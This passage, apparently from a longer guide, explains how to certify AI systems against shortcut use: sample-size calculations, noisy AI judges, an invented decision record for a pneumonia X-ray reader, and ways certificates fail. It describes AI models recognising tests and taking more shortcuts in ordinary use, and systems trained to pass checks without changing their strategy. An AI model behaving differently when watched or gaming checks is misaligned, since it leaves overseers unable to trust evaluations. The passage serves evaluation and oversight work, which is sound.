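The ratio of 20 is a judgement about the relative harm of a wrong pass and a wrong refusal. A wrong pass may lead to missed pneumonia at many hospitals, while a wrong refusal deprives patients of a system that would have helped them. The developer benefits from a low ratio, so a regulator or the buyer should set it before anyone sees the results.

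### How many solutions to inspect

A system may mix strategies, so the certificate should set a limit on how often the system uses a shortcut. Suppose the limit is 5 percent. If the true rate were exactly 5 percent, the chance of finding no shortcuts in *n* randomly chosen solutions would be 0.95ⁿ. For 59 solutions this is 0.0485, so if evaluators find no shortcuts in 59 solutions, they can rule out a rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

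This assumes that reviewers notice every shortcut. If they catch only 80 percent, a shortcut rate of 5 percent looks to them like 4 percent, and they need to review 74 solutions, because 0.96⁷⁴ ≈ 0.049.

| Rate to reject | Solutions needed if reviewers catch every shortcut | If they catch 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 36 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 74 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 373 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 748 |

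Veterinary authorities use the same calculation to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* calculates that a country must test 106 herds to rule out infection in 3.5 percent of its herds, assuming a blood test that detects 80 percent of infections. The formula above gives the same number.

Many research test sets are too small to verify strict limits on error rates. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tests 25 patients for each combination of drain and disease. A system that makes no errors on the 25 patients in one combination could still have an error rate of 11 percent for that combination, according to the formula for zero events in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*.

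The 95 percent level is also not a 95 percent probability that the system is sound. Suppose the system either never uses the shortcut or uses it 5 percent of the time. Finding no shortcuts in 59 solutions multiplies the odds of "never" by 1/0.0485, or about 20.6. If the certifier started with even odds, the probability of "never" rises to 0.954, just above 95 percent. If the certifier started with a probability of 30 percent, it rises to 0.90, and reaching 95 percent would take 75 solutions without the shortcut.

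Finding one shortcut doesn't prove that the system's shortcut rate is above the limit. A system that uses a shortcut only 1 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of showing at least one in 59 solutions. A plan that allows one shortcut in 93 solutions gives the same protection against a 5 percent rate, and a system with a 1 percent rate would pass it 76 percent of the time instead of 55 percent. The certifier has to choose the plan beforehand, because inspecting another 34 solutions only after the first sample fails gives the system a second chance to pass.

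Reviewers also raise false alarms, especially when they are AI judges working through thousands of solutions. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small sample, use it to estimate the judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and adjust the limit to match. With a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, a system exactly at the 5 percent limit would have this share of its solutions flagged:

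0.02 + (0.80 − 0.02) × 0.05 = 0.059

The cutoff must be lower than that, to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. If the judge reads 2,000 solutions, and people have labelled 100 shortcuts and 400 sound solutions, Feng and colleagues' formula gives a cutoff of about 4.5 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labelling more sound solutions would help more than labelling more shortcuts. Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments and unsafe answers, so a certifier would need to confirm that it works for shortcuts.

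### Why one run is not enough

One run cannot show how a system solves a particular item. In Beger and colleagues' repeat runs on the ConceptARC puzzles, each model's rule received the same label all three times for only about 55 percent of the grids. Between pairs of runs, the labels matched 66 to 71 percent of the time. The answers also varied, with Claude Sonnet 4 consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52 percent of the grids.

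One run per puzzle can still give a fair estimate of the overall rate of shortcut use, provided there are many puzzles. Repeating a few puzzles is a poor substitute, because runs on the same puzzle tend to resemble each other. If o3 had picked its kind of rule afresh each time, at its overall rates, two runs would have matched about 47 percent of the time. They actually matched 68 percent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4. By the formula used earlier for related language models, three runs on each of 20 puzzles are worth

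60 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 33

independent solutions. Finding no shortcuts in 33 rules out only rates above about 9 percent. The certifier should therefore spread most of the runs over different items, and repeat some of them to see which ones trigger a shortcut only occasionally.

### A decision record for the X-ray reader

The record below applies these rules to the pneumonia reader. All the results are invented.

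| Entry | Result | Bearing on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 2.1, scanners A, B and C. Hospital, scanner, markers and signs of treatment change fewer than 1 in 200 answers | Written before testing |
| Cost of errors | A wrong pass costs 20 times a wrong refusal | Requires a probability above 0.952 |
| Accuracy at four new hospitals | Within the claimed limits at each | Does not identify the strategy |
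| Markers exchanged between hospitals | 0 of 600 answers changed | Rejects a rate of 1 in 200 or more |
| Tubes edited out | 0 of 600 answers changed | Same, but relies on the same editing software |
| Areas the reader highlights | In the lungs in 97 percent of images | Little weight |
| Internal hospital pattern exchanged | 12 of 600 answers changed, all involving scanner C | Conflicts with the marker test |
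| Scanner C's grain added to images from A and B | 15 of 600 answers changed | Explains the conflict |
| Decision on this claim | Refused | The scanner affects too many answers |
| Narrower claim, scanners A and B only | No answers changed in any test on 1,200 new images | Less than a 0.1 percent chance of a listed shortcut |
| Search for unlisted shortcuts | Found 27 of 30 that a colleague had planted in similar readers | Chance of an unlisted shortcut falls from 30 to 4.1 percent |
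| Decision on the narrower claim | Certified, with a probability of 0.958 | Expires after 12 months, or earlier if something triggers a retest |

The certifier needed new images to test the narrower claim because it had formed that claim from the old results. The 0.1 percent figure assumes that, before the new test, the certifier saw a 20 percent chance that the system used a listed shortcut on scanners A and B.

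The decision to certify is close. If the certifier had found 26 of the 30 planted shortcuts instead of 27, the chance of an unlisted one would have been 5.4 percent, and the certifier would have refused. Starting from a 40 percent chance of an unlisted shortcut instead of 30 percent would also have reversed the decision. A careful certifier would plant more shortcuts before signing, since that search now matters more than testing another thousand X-rays with exchanged markers.

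### How certificates fail later

A certificate describes a system at one time and under certain conditions, and either can change.

| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New version | Any change to the weights, image processing or decision threshold | Suspend the certificate for the new version until it passes the diagnostic items again |
| New prompts, tools or users | Requests or patients outside the certified conditions, or actions in the logs that never occurred in testing | Exclude the new use until the certifier has tested it |
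| Leaked items | Better results on old items than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty | Discard the old items and retest with unseen ones |
| Training against the strategy check | That check improves, but checks the developer has not seen do not | Ignore the trained check and retest with the others |
| Recognising the test | More shortcuts in ordinary use than on matching test items | Retest with items that resemble ordinary use, or withhold the certificate |

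A new version needs retesting even if its score stays the same, as the 100 copies of BERT showed. A new tool can matter as much as a new version, because an agent that gains access to the web can look up answers it previously had to work out.

Some changes are unannounced, so the certifier should also inspect a sample of solutions from real use. Suppose reviewers who catch 80 percent of shortcuts read 59 solutions a month. If the rate of shortcut use rose to 10 percent, they would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one in a month. At a steady rate of 1 percent, they would still catch one in 38 percent of months. After catching one shortcut, the certifier should therefore inspect a larger sample and withdraw the certificate only if that sample fails. The fixed expiry date covers changes that neither the triggers nor the monthly sample reveals.

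Training against a check is harder to judge, because it may also remove the shortcut. In a further experiment, Xing and colleagues added redrawn X-rays to the training data. Under the strongest bias, this reduced the share of answers that changed with the beam's direction from 59 to 11.5 percent. The network may have stopped relying on the direction. But the test also used redrawn images, so the network may have learned to handle redrawing in particular. Testing it on real X-rays of the same patients taken in both directions would help show which explanation is right.

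Explanations are even easier to improve without changing the strategy. A reader rewarded for highlighting the lungs may highlight them every time and still rely on the scanner's grain. The certifier should ask which checks the developer used in training and keep at least one check secret.

The concern that a system will recognise a test applies mainly to language models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

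However, a model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had limited effect on their behaviour. These studies did not measure shortcuts, so the certifier has to check directly whether a model takes them more or less often when tested, by presenting the same tasks once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work.

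*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily models can recognise a given test, which could help a certifier choose items that are harder to recognise. The measurement needs care, because the choice of model to write the examples of ordinary use accounted for 11 percent of the variation in results and could change which models ranked highest. A question that revealed one model's ability to recognise tests could also work little better than chance on another.

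### What a second assessor needs

A second assessor should be able to check the decision without trusting the first. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the test conditions, the system's response and its score. The paper's archive, OpenEval, contains more than 10 million responses in this form. It stores the original item separately from the input the model received, which would let an assessor of the X-ray reader confirm that it received each edited image.

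Item-level records can reveal problems that don't show up in a total score. One test in the archive asks models to deduce facts such as which animal Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, every item with the answer "sheep" fell into one group and nearly every item with the answer "wolf" into another. The results therefore seem to depend on which animals a model tends to choose as well as on its ability to deduce.

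Publishing items makes leaks more likely. The paper suggests keeping some items back, giving access only to verified users, or releasing items after a fixed delay. The certifier could give the items to the second assessor at once and publish them after the certificate expires. Sharing X-rays would also require protecting patients' privacy.

The assessor also needs to know what went wrong during testing. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) review their own attempt to check five safety benchmarks by editing the items and seeing whether two small language models changed their answers. One edit was meant to relabel the answer options, but the scoring program built its own prompts and did not use the new labels. On two benchmarks, every "edited" item was therefore identical to the original, which would make any model look perfectly stable. While fixing this error, they introduced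 another, which they found only by inspecting the raw scores.

The same mistake could give the X-ray reader a false pass. If the program pasted markers onto copies that the reader never received, 0 of 600 answers would change. The certifier can guard against this by running the program on a reader trained to rely on markers and confirming that that reader fails.

For each error, Li and colleagues want the record to contain eight things:

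- a fixed label and the type of error
- the date and how someone found it
- the results it affected
- the wrong figure, as a reader would have seen it
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
- the correction, with a test that fails on the old code
- the change in each affected result
- whether anything remains uncorrected

This single case study doesn't show how often such errors occur. But the errors weren't visible in the final figures, so an assessor who received only those figures could not have found them.

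Certifiers should publish refusals as well as certificates in a common register. Suppose a system that should fail has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If its developer takes it to five certifiers who test independently, the chance that at least one passes it is 23 percent. A buyer who sees only the certificate would not know about any refusals.
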